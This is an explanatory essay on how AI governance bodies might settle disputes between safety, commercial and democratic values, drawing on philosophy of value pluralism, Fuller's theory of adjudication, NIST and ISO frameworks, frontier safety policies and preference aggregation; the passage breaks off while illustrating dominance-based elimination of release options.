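# How AI governance institutions can settle disputes between safety, commercial and democratic values

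## What a value dispute is and what it takes to settle one

AI governance consists of the laws, company rules and institutions through which people direct how artificial intelligence develops and what it does. Much of it concerns the few companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies have to prevent harm, earn money and answer to the public, and some decisions advance one of these aims but set back another. Someone then has to decide which aim to compromise, and how far. Courts, regulators and company boards made such decisions long before AI companies existed, so anyone designing a new institution can draw on their record as well as on the short history of AI.

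### Safety, commercial and democratic values

Safety values concern preventing harm. For example, a model should not act against the people who run it or help someone build a weapon. Commercial values include revenue, growth, investors' returns and a product's usefulness to the people who pay for it. Democratic values concern who has a say, and they include respect for the decisions of an elected government. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, says that to meet democratic values, AI governance must at minimum be representative, transparent and accountable.

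Almost everyone supports these values in the abstract, so a list of agreed principles settles little. For example, *What Do We Want From AI?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that people who all favour fairness still disagree vehemently about what is fair in hiring or college admissions. Instructions to AI models have the same weakness. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it.

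Suppose a company has a new model ready for release. Its safety staff want more testing, its sales staff have customers waiting, and outside groups say the public should have a part in the decision. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), for example, calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast the most advanced AI should develop. In a release decision like this, safety, commercial and democratic values can each conflict with the other two.

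The conflict between safety and commercial values is familiar, since testing a product delays its sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently explained how his company's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. As Austin reports, he argued that society should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for the sake of people's agency. Altman was defending users' freedom as well as the product's benefits, and people who take commercial positions often appeal to another value in this way.

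Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this trade, which brings commercial and democratic values into conflict. In a poll that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. If the poll is a good guide to what people want, a company that keeps to its launch schedule acts against that majority. It may not be a good guide, because a poll captures one moment and opinions about a new technology can change quickly as people learn more, according to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology.

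Safety and democratic values can also conflict over whether an unelected safety body may overrule what voters or users want. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract language that would have let the US Defense Department use its technology for "all lawful purposes", and insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the department formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a supply chain risk. Rosen (2026), who heads a technology policy programme at Oxford, calls this move unprecedented against an American company. Department officials believed that elected leaders and military commanders should make operational decisions, according to eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw the underlying question as whether governments or the firms that build AI systems should decide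 how armed forces use them.

Both sides of that dispute could appeal to democracy. The officials answered to an elected president, while a limit on mass surveillance protects the citizens who hold a president to account. Voters can also be more cautious than a safety body. If most of them want a pause and the body approves a release, it is overruling them.

### Value disputes and what they are mixed with

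A value dispute is a disagreement about what matters, or how much it matters, that remains when the parties agree on the facts. For example, a company's safety and sales staff might accept the same estimates of the chance that a new model will contribute to serious harm and of what delaying its launch will cost. If they then agree on a launch date, their earlier disagreement was factual, and more testing or better market research could have ended it. If they still disagree, they are weighing the same harm and cost differently.

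A conflict of interest can exist without a value dispute. A sales manager whose bonus depends on an early launch may hold the same values as the safety team and still judge the evidence badly. The remedy is to change the bonus or the decision-maker. In a power struggle, the parties disagree over who gets to decide, whatever the decision turns out to be, so they need a clear allocation of authority more than a ruling on the model.

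Real disputes mix all of these. The facts about a new model are uncertain, so people's values affect how much evidence they demand before they act. Someone with money at stake has reason to present the matter as one of principle, and someone losing the argument has reason to challenge the judge's authority. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how hard it can be to separate these elements afterwards. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found a breakdown in trust, but *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. One can read the episode as a conflict between safety and commerce, a matter of honesty or a fight for control, and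 each reading calls for a different remedy.

### Plural values and options that resist ranking

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one. It offers one explanation of why some disagreements persist after people agree on the facts. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher most closely associated with the view, held that nobody can fully realise justice and mercy, or liberty and equality, at the same time. Chang (2013) explains in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that a political ideology built around a single fundamental value must therefore sacrifice others.

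Pluralism is a claim about fundamental values, which matter in their own right. A derivative value matters because it serves another value. A company's revenue, for example, may matter only because it pays for wages and research. Pluralists cite regret as support for their view. If a company rightly delays a model that would have helped doctors, patients lose something that the extra safety does not replace. A person who chooses the larger of two sums of money has no such loss to regret.

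Plural values can also produce options that nobody can rank. Two options are incommensurable when neither is determinately better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and it is tempting to call them equal. An argument that Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument tells against this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out in steps, which apply to Raz's case as follows:

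1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. A legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical career.
4. So the two original careers were not equally good either, because a small improvement to one of two equal options would have made it the better one.

The release decision can have the same structure. If launching now and testing for longer were exactly equal in value, a customer's offer of slightly more money for an early launch should settle the choice, but few people who found the choice hard would think the offer settled it.

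Chang uses slightly different terms. She calls values incommensurable when they lack a common unit of measurement, but stresses that people can often rank things without one, as in a list of priorities. She also argues that some options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Monists reply that a common scale always exists. On their view, safety, income and self-government matter because each contributes to one basic value, such as well-being, and choosing between them is hard only because the contributions are hard to measure. They also argue that regret is compatible with a single basic value. If a person can give ten units of pleasure to one friend or five to another, the first option is better, but the second friend still goes without. The small-improvement argument may also reveal ignorance rather than incommensurability, since someone who does not know which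 career is better would also find that a small rise in salary fails to settle the choice.

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that if two things can both be more or less good, in the same sense of "good", then one of them is at least as good as the other. They hold that this principle belongs to the same logic of comparative words that makes it sound like a contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but the soup no better than the dessert. The principle rules out incommensurable options in Raz's sense, though a pluralist about basic values could accept it.

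An institution can settle value disputes without first settling whether monists or pluralists are right. Even if a single scale of value exists, it can't help safety and sales staff resolve a disagreement if nobody can read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) explains that the standard that makes an action right may be a poor procedure for choosing one, so a monist can still advise people to decide as if values were plural. The two views do lead a designer to expect different things from further study. If monists are right, better measurement should keep narrowing a dispute, but if pluralists are right, some disputes will survive any amount of measurement, and the decider will have to choose between options when reason doesn't settle which to take. Such a choice can still meet a standard described by the economist Amartya Sen, that the chosen option be no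 worse than any other. But either outcome would meet that standard, so the losing side's grounds for accepting the result have to come largely from who decided and how.

### Adjudication and the alternatives

Adjudication means settling a dispute through an authorised decider who hears the parties, applies a stated standard and gives reasons. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that the way the parties take part distinguishes adjudication. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) derives the need for an impartial judge from the affected party's assured opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Impartiality alone does not make a decision adjudication, since a judge at a livestock fair is also impartial but does not owe the animals' owners a hearing.

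In bargaining, the parties trade until each prefers the deal to no deal. In Fuller's example, a farmer with too many potatoes exchanges some for onions, and nobody asks him to defend the exchange on general grounds. The sales and safety staff could agree on a launch date this way, but their deal might ignore the interests of everyone else. Voters do not have to give reasons either.

Optimisation means picking the option that scores highest on a fixed measure, and it works well once someone has chosen that measure. Spizzirri argues that more sophisticated versions only postpone that choice. A computer can find the options that no alternative beats on every count, but choosing among them still takes a weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human judgement. Command means that a superior decides without having to hear anyone or explain, which is quicker. A chief executive who sets the launch date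 alone is using command, even if the choice is wise.

Fuller argued that adjudication does not suit every problem. He gave the example of a Mrs Timken, who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying who should get which. Whether a museum wants the Cézanne may depend on whether it has already received the Renoir, so there is no single issue on which the two sides can bring evidence. Fuller called such problems "polycentric" and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. He thought that only managerial direction or contract could deal with the severe cases, but that nearly every dispute has some polycentric elements. In the release example, the parties can argue before a judge about whether the model meets a stated safety standard, but they could not usefully argue there about how to divide all the company's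 computers and engineers between testing, products and research, because each allocation would alter the case for the rest.

### Keeping the tension productive

A ruling ends one dispute, but the same values will conflict again at the next release. Productive tension is a state in which each competing value keeps a defender with enough power to prevent its elimination, and decisions still get made. It breaks down if one value wins outright, as when a company ignores its safety staff until they leave or is so cautious that it goes out of business. It also breaks down if each side blocks the other. The resulting deadlock preserves the status quo, keeping an unreleased model off the market and a released one in use.

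The best-known evidence that organisations can sustain such a state comes from outside AI. In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) studied French social enterprises that run businesses to bring people back into work. In data from 2003 to 2007, a founding team's early emphasis on the social mission improved social results directly but also weakened them by lowering economic productivity. Comparing individual enterprises, the researchers found that one effective approach was to give social and commercial work to separate groups and create "spaces of negotiation" where the groups discussed their trade-offs. One enterprise, for example, required both production supervisors and social counsellors to contribute to staff appraisals. The tensions remained, but people came to see them as "positive confrontations", according to the study's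 text as quoted by Associations Now (2016).

Pache, Battilana and Spencer later reached a similar conclusion about boards. Guaranteed representation for each of an organisation's aims, combined with leadership that helps directors understand one another, helps a board keep attending to several goals. These findings make productive tension a reasonable design aim for an AI company. They are weaker evidence that the same methods would still work with as much money at stake as there is in AI. The negotiating groups in the French enterprises were also made up entirely of insiders, and the wider public was not represented.

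### Who can decide today, and five questions to ask

Several bodies could decide the release example today. Executives normally decide first, and a board of directors can overrule or dismiss them, though the events at OpenAI showed that employees and investors can undo a dismissal. At some companies, a trust or foundation chooses directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints those of OpenAI's commercial company. The role of regulators depends on the country. The European Union's AI Act is binding law. In the United States, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment gives no public authority the power to receive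 reports or impose sanctions. Courts can decide only when someone brings them a legal claim, as happened after the supply chain designation of Anthropic.

A body can have the power to stop a release and still be badly equipped to settle a value dispute. Five questions help to tell the difference:

1. Who may bring a dispute? The answer might be directors only, or any employee, or people outside the company whom the decision affects.
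2. Who decides, and does that person or body stand to gain from one outcome?
3. By what standard? A decider who has no stated standard can give reasons, but nobody can check them against anything.
4. With what binding effect? Advice that executives may ignore differs from an order that stops a launch.
5. Who can review the decision, and can the reviewer change it?

These questions are a working test, not an established standard. The first three have a precedent in Fuller, who noted that "to accuse" presupposes an accuser, someone who hears the accusation and a principle for condemning the act. The test also includes binding effect and review because a well-reasoned ruling is of little use if the company can ignore it or nobody can correct it when it is wrong.

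Suppose the chief executive decides alone in the release example. The safety staff can object if their managers pass the objection on, and the outside groups cannot object at all. No written standard applies. The decision binds the whole company, and only the board could revisit it, probably after the launch. The company would get a launch date quickly, but the safety staff and the outside groups would have no stated reasons to examine and no one to appeal to.

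## Checking whether an existing governance framework can settle value disputes

Many organisations that build or use AI already follow a governance framework, such as a list of ethical principles, a risk-management standard or their own safety policy. Before designing a new institution, it makes sense to check whether one of these frameworks could settle the dispute. This involves finding where someone has to choose between values, then asking the five questions about that choice.

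### How to find the value choice

Few frameworks label their value choices, which are usually hidden in words such as "balance", "appropriate" or "acceptable" that can fit opposite decisions. One test is to imagine two people who agree on all the facts and apply the same passage honestly. If one could release a model and the other could hold it back, the passage leaves a value choice to whoever applies it.

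The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes guidance on managing AI risk. NIST's *Manage* includes a step in which "a determination is made" about whether an AI system's development or deployment should proceed, and describes weighing the system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. In the release example, the safety staff and the sales staff could both carry out this step in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, because it doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk. The phrase "a determination is made" also doesn't identify who decides, so the reader has to look elsewhere for that.

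A value choice can also be expressed as a number, such as the highest level of risk at which a company will release a model. The company makes the value choice when it sets that level, and the engineers who later measure a model's risk only apply it.

Editing a framework can be a value choice too. The current online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) records that in July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from this framework, its main AI guidance. An elected government arguably has a better claim to make such a change than the staff of a standards agency. But an organisation that adopts the revised text also adopts that value choice, perhaps without noticing.

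### Lists of ethical principles

*Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) summarises the five principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. Automated systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should respect privacy. People should know when a system is in use and receive an explanation of how it affects decisions about them. They should also be able to choose a human alternative and reach a person who can deal with problems.

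These five principles can conflict, and they include no order of priority. If a bank tells customers exactly how its system detects fraud, fraudsters also learn how to avoid detection, which makes the system less effective.

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group wrote that tensions between these principles have no fixed solution and called for accountable methods of deliberation to deal with them. One of its examples was predictive policing, which may reduce crime but can involve surveillance that restricts people's liberty. The group also wanted whoever makes a trade-off to document the reasons and answer for the decision. The guidelines went further than most lists of principles in addressing these conflicts,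 but they were voluntary, and each organisation still had to choose who would decide.

In the release example, the safety staff could cite the principle of preventing harm, the sales staff the principle of doing good, since an effective product helps people, and the outside groups the principle of respecting people's autonomy. Anyone may complain that the company has broken a principle, but nobody has a duty to hear the complaint. The right to reach a human being helps people challenge what an automated system did to them, but it gives them no way to challenge the decision to release the system.

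### Risk-management standards

NIST's voluntary framework is meant for organisations of every size and sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) acknowledges that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. For example, when data are sparse, privacy techniques can make a system less accurate, which affects decisions about fairness. Analysts can show that such a trade-off exists and measure its size, but NIST notes that these analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". According to NIST, that choice depends on the values at play, and organisations should make it in a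 way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable".

The framework contains parts of a standard. It treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and it gives risks of serious injury or death the most urgent priority. If the new model could contribute to deaths, the second rule favours the safety staff. But that rule does not settle how small a chance of death the company may accept, or how long customers should wait while the testers try to reduce it.

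It is harder to identify who decides. According to NIST, deciding whether AI is an appropriate tool for a purpose is the "joint responsibility of all AI actors", a group that includes the organisations and individuals who deploy or operate AI. NIST also notes that a developer may see the seven characteristics differently from a deployer. If the two disagree, joint responsibility does not establish which of them decides. A broad set of interested parties should inform the decision, but that does not give them the authority to make it.

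NIST's framework also recommends that organisations let users and affected communities report problems and appeal a system's outcomes. This would help someone whose loan application an AI system wrongly refused. But appealing an outcome is different from appealing the company's earlier decision about how much accuracy to give up for privacy, which shaped every outcome.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, called the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), the draft remains voluntary and keeps the four functions. It puts more emphasis on using risk management to realise AI's benefits and clarifies organisations' roles in managing risk. Anyone who wants the framework to include a named decision-maker for trade-offs can ask for one until comments close on 8 February.

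The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is stricter in form, because an organisation has to meet its requirements to conform. Its introduction lists "the need to strike the appropriate balance between governance mechanisms and innovation" among the factors that influence how an organisation sets up its system, but the organisation decides for itself what that balance is.

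ISO/IEC define an interested party broadly, as any person or organisation that can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe itself to be affected, so the outside groups in the release example would qualify. The standard has a clause on understanding these parties' needs and expectations, but a company can understand an objection and still reject it. Other clauses cover impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. These are useful against a company that skips its own process. But if the company carries out the impact assessment, records a serious risk and accepts it because customers are waiting, an auditor who checks the process would have much less to object to.

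### Companies' frontier safety frameworks

Some developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for their most capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are two examples. A typical framework names a few severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each. The company then commits to particular safeguards for any model that crosses a threshold.

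Unlike a list of principles, this gives safety staff a specific commitment to point to if the new model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards are not ready. They need not argue about how much revenue a given harm is worth, because the company already made that choice when it decided which dangers to include and where to set the thresholds.

An exception in a framework can reopen a value dispute. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision. Two people who agree about the risks could still disagree about whether to use the exception. One might think that restraint achieves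 little once a rival has released its model, while the other thinks a company should not add to a danger just because someone else created it.

The company that writes a framework of this type also applies it and can rewrite it. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously, which is a check on executives who ignore their own rules. But a badly chosen threshold does not breach the policy, so this channel does not cover it. Outsiders who think a threshold is too high or too low normally have no formal way to contest it unless a law such as the EU's AI Act gives a regulator that power.

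### Alignment methods that aggregate preferences

Developers also try to handle disagreements about values inside the model, by training it on many people's preferences. In a common method, raters compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices, and the developer then trains the main model to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for the prediction is:

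P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is one half when the scores are equal, and it rises towards one as A's score increases relative to B's. Each response has the same score whoever is rating it, so the formula can't represent differences in what groups of people want.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three policies for the new model:

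- Group 1 prefers launching now to testing for longer, and testing for longer to holding a citizens' assembly.
- Group 2 prefers testing for longer to an assembly, and an assembly to launching now.
- Group 3 prefers an assembly to launching now, and launching now to testing for longer.

Two-thirds of people prefer launching to testing, two-thirds prefer testing to an assembly, and two-thirds prefer an assembly to launching. Majority voting on pairs therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Because the three policies are in symmetrical positions, their best-fitting scores are all equal, and the scoring formula predicts an even split on every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would think the public was indifferent, even though everyone has a clear ranking and the rankings conflict.

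Real projects lose information in simpler ways. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an attempt to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces, with help from 30 community organisations. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The researchers used majority voting to turn these judgements into training pairs of preferred and rejected images, so a vote of 51 to 49 produces the same training pair as a unanimous vote.

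People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, so the method improved the results. But neutral judgements remained common. Mushkani suggests that a neutral answer may reflect "balanced trade-offs", too little visual evidence, or a disagreement that nobody should force into a choice between two images. The project comes from Mushkani's earlier work, and it illustrates how the loss happens but doesn't measure how common it is.

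Better aggregation can repair some of this, for example by keeping every individual vote or training a model to offer several reasonable answers. But somebody still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their replies. Raters usually lack what Mushkani calls "procedural standing", the ability to influence, contest, revise or appeal decisions about a system in addition to supplying data for it. Without it, a person who is outvoted has no one to complain to and may never learn that a vote took place.

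### Why the choice stays open

One explanation is that people could agree on principles only because the principles were vague. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued this in 2019, when companies and governments were publishing many lists of AI principles. He noted that the lists resembled the classic principles of medical ethics, but that AI development lacked much of what makes those principles work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, have a long professional history, and face legal and professional sanctions. AI developers had no equivalent, so apparent agreement on words such as "fairness" could hide deep political disagreement.

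In the same year, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge recommended that AI ethics concentrate on the tensions between principles, such as the tension between using people's data to improve public services and respecting their privacy. Consistent with that advice, NIST's 2023 framework names its trade-offs openly, but it leaves others to resolve them. Vagueness therefore cannot be the whole explanation for unresolved disputes.

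Some people may design a framework without saying who settles value disputes because they expect disagreement to disappear. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, call this expectation the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. Anyone who accepts the axiom will treat a value dispute as a mistake that better reasoning should correct, and will see more need for research than for someone with the authority to decide.

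Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argue that much thinking about AI alignment rests on the axiom that ethics will converge. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry, and argue that people can likewise work on AI safety without assuming convergence.

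Leibo and colleagues also cite evidence that some disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. This evidence does not refute the axiom that people would agree under ideal conditions, because no study can create those conditions. A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could add that it requires an AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes coincide, and need not assume they coincide everywhere. But someone would have to judge where they coincide, and Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always carry assumptions from a particular moral tradition. Whether people would agree after unlimited reflection also matters little to an institution that has to rule on a release this month.

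Leibo and colleagues offer four design principles in place of convergence:

1. Contextual grounding gives an AI system information about its situation, such as the place and people's social roles, so that it can behave appropriately there.
2. Community customisation lets different communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within the limits that the wider society sets.
3. Continual adaptation keeps updating a system's behaviour in response to approval and disapproval.
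4. Polycentric governance spreads decisions over several overlapping authorities, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators, each with a defined role.

These principles suit disputes in which different people can have different things. For example, a comedy-writing assistant can make jokes that would be out of place in technical support. A release decision is harder to divide, since a company cannot both publish a model's weights and keep them secret. Polycentric governance also needs a rule for when two authorities disagree about the same decision. Leibo and colleagues include courts and legislatures among the mechanisms that hold divided societies together, and note that people may accept an unfavourable ruling because they regard the process as valid. Their argument therefore supports adjudication, although none of their four principles provides for it.

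Frameworks can also miss a value choice because it looks like a technical one. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) examines a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) loaded the service with publicly available arrest photos and searched for matches with members of Congress. The service wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk task.

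The threshold is the level of confidence above which the service reports a match. Raising it means the police stop fewer innocent people but miss more of the people they are looking for. Engineers can measure both kinds of error at every setting, but the two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about which setting is safe enough for police work. According to Dobbe and colleagues, Amazon judged safety by the purposes it and its business customers had designed the service for, while the ACLU judged it by the protection of vulnerable people. They conclude that either one definition must take priority or both sides need clearer distinctions and a consistent external standard.

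Dobbe and colleagues draw on Chang's idea that options can be on a par, in which case no calculation can rank them and people have to commit to one. They want channels for dissent during a system's design, training and use, so that people can object before a setting becomes hard to change. Wa Nkongolo (2026) likewise argues in *Pluralism in AI Governance* that technical fixes alone cannot resolve trade-offs such as the one between transparency and security. A practical first step is to list the thresholds and default settings that engineers chose and record who approved each one.

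### The case for leaving choices open

Some vagueness may be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that people often act together through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, some people can support a law that protects an endangered species because the species is useful to humans, and others because it matters in its own right. If they had to agree on the reason first, they might never pass the law. Similarly, a safety team and a sales team could both accept a three-month delay, one to prevent harm and the other to protect the company's reputation.

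Sunstein's argument supports lists of principles less than it may seem to. He was most interested in judges who agree on the result of a particular case and on fairly narrow reasons for it. A list of AI principles instead records agreement at the most abstract level and leaves the particular case open. Sunstein recognised that this can also work. Constitutions often contain broad phrases that their drafters understood differently, but courts later decide what those phrases require. Vague AI principles could work the same way if somebody had the job of applying them to cases and explaining the results.

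Mulligan and Bamberger argue that existing agencies responsible for particular fields, such as health or finance, can protect public values if they have enough technical expertise and involve the public. They were arguing against a popular proposal for a single AI regulator. Sam Altman endorsed a new agency to license the most capable systems at a Senate hearing in 2023, and in 2024 four senators warned that dividing oversight between agencies would leave gaps for rich companies to exploit.

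Mulligan and Bamberger object that AI is not an industry in the way aviation was when Congress created a regulator for it. AI has uses in every field, and the right balance between values differs from one to the next. They add that a specialist agency would face a few wealthy companies with similar interests, which could more easily capture it. An existing agency also has a legal mandate and knows its own field. If a new body took over, firms might use its general rules to escape stricter ones.

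The US Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy shows how expertise and participation can make a value choice visible. The technique adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can work out an individual's answers. More noise gives more privacy but less accurate figures. The bureau published sample data from different versions of the technique, so people who relied on census figures could see how each version would affect them. They could then argue about the actual trade-off, which would have been hard to do from a technical description.

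This approach answers the five questions better than a voluntary framework, at least within one field. An agency is clearly the decider, legislation gives it a standard, its rules can bind companies, and people can often challenge its decisions in court. The approach fits the release example less well, because a general-purpose model affects health, finance, education and security, and no single field's agency has the authority to weigh them against each other. Mulligan and Bamberger list the lack of a forum for deciding how to prioritise values among the weaknesses of existing institutions.

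Their evidence also raises doubts about whether their approach can last. They cite the Biden administration's AI policies, which Mulligan helped run as a White House official, as examples of it, but President Trump revoked the central executive order on 20 January 2025. Supporters of sectoral agencies can reply that the agencies and their founding laws outlasted the order, and that a new AI regulator would have faced the same change of government.

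### Which part is missing

Lists of principles don't say who decides a dispute, how to rank the principles or how to appeal. NIST's framework contains parts of a standard but no single decision-maker, and the appeals it recommends concern what a system does to a person. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation's management can decide, but it largely sets its own standard. Frontier safety frameworks and preference aggregation each have a decision-maker and a standard, but their main gap is the lack of an appeal to anyone outside the company.

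A company can therefore often fix its existing framework. A company that follows NIST's guidance could name who decides trade-offs and publish the reasons for each decision. A company with a frontier safety framework would gain more by letting an outside body hear objections to its thresholds. The table applies the five questions to the choice between values in each case and includes sectoral agencies for comparison.

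| Framework | Who may bring a dispute | Who decides | By what standard | Binding effect | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of principles | Anyone may complain, but nobody has to respond | Nobody in particular | Unranked principles | None, unless a law or contract adds it | Nobody in particular |
| NIST framework | Interested parties may give their views | "AI actors" jointly | Transparent and justifiable, with priority for risks of death or serious injury | Voluntary | Whoever the organisation chooses; recommended appeals cover a system's outcomes |
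| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation considers interested parties' expectations | The organisation's management | An "appropriate balance" that the organisation sets | Required for conformity, but adoption is voluntary | Auditors and management, who mainly check the process |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Mostly staff, who can report breaches | Company executives, sometimes with the board | Capability thresholds that the company sets | Binds the company until it changes the policy | The board; outsiders only where a law provides for it |
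| Preference aggregation | Raters supply preferences but usually cannot object | The developer, who chooses the raters and the rule | A mathematical rule for combining preferences | Built into the model's behaviour | The developer |
| Sectoral agencies | Depends on the law in each field | Agency officials | Legislation for that field | Legally binding within the field | Usually the courts |

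## Sorting the dispute and removing options that are worse on every count

A dispute over a release can be confused even when everyone knows who will decide it. Safety staff, sales staff and outside groups may mean different things by "risk", and some may defend an option that is worse than another in every respect. Sorting the dispute first gives the decision-maker fewer options to compare and a clearer view of what the parties disagree about.

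Karl de Fine Licht, a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, sets out a method for settling such disputes in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025). He uses analysis to settle the parts of a dispute that analysis can settle, and a fair procedure to settle the rest. He wrote for public agencies, but a company could follow most of the steps.

### The eight steps

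Steps 1 and 2 sort the dispute, steps 3 and 4 narrow the options, and steps 5 to 8 form the procedure for whatever remains:

1. Define the values. State what each one means in this case and how to measure it.
2. Classify the conflict. Find out which fundamental values are at stake, and whether the conflict is between those or only between derivative ones.
3. Eliminate options that are clearly inferior to another option.
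4. Look for technical fixes that would serve several values at once, and record the conflicts that remain.
5. Deliberate with the people affected, under fair conditions.
6. Decide, by a vote or another way of combining views. Record the reasons and plan how to monitor the results.
7. Let people appeal, and review the decision regularly.
8. Enforce the procedure through an oversight body, audits and consequences for breaking the rules.

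The classification in step 2 matters because people can often settle a conflict between derivative values by asking which option better serves the deeper value behind both. Suppose the safety team has one week left and could spend it on more tests or on better instructions for users. Both matter because they prevent harm, so the team can ask which would prevent more. Preventing harm and respecting a public vote may share no deeper value that could settle a conflict between them.

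A public agency can take its fundamental values from the constitution and the law. A company would need another source, such as its charter, and its staff might disagree about whether revenue is a fundamental value.

Eight steps are too many for a small disagreement. De Fine Licht expects senior officials to use the full process for major policies, while managers and frontline staff apply the results to particular systems and cases. Laursen, Crowley and Gonnerman, in *Basic steps for dealing with problematic value pluralism*, offer research teams a quicker process. A team first identifies how its values conflict. It can then change the project to avoid the problem, adopt some members' values, compromise, or work out new shared values. If none of these works, it can disband. This process is sensible for colleagues, but it gives no role to people outside the team.

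### Three rules for removing options

The figures below, invented for the release example, illustrate the elimination rules in step 3. All the parties in the example accept these figures, so any remaining disagreement is about values.

| Option | Expected harm | Worst-case harm | Revenue forgone | Share of user-weeks served in the first 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 | 9 | $0 | 100% |
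| Vetted customers only | 2 | 3 | $60m | 20% |
| Delay 8 weeks for tests | 2 | 4 | $40m | 69% |
| Delay 16 weeks with no added tests | 2 | 4 | $80m | 38% |

Harm is scored from 0 to 10, with higher scores being worse. Expected harm is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, while worst-case harm is the most serious outcome the testers find plausible. A user-week is one customer having the model for one week, so with an eight-week delay, customers have the model for 18 of 26 weeks, or 69%. The 16-week delay reduces harm even without tests because it gives outside security teams longer to prepare.

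**Dominance** removes an option if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Write vᵢ(x) for how well option x does on criterion i, with higher values being better. Then x dominates y if:

vᵢ(x) ≥ vᵢ(y) for every criterion i, and vⱼ(x) > vⱼ(y) for at least one criterion j

The eight-week delay dominates the 16-week delay. The two are equally harmful on either measure, but the longer one costs twice as much and serves fewer customers.

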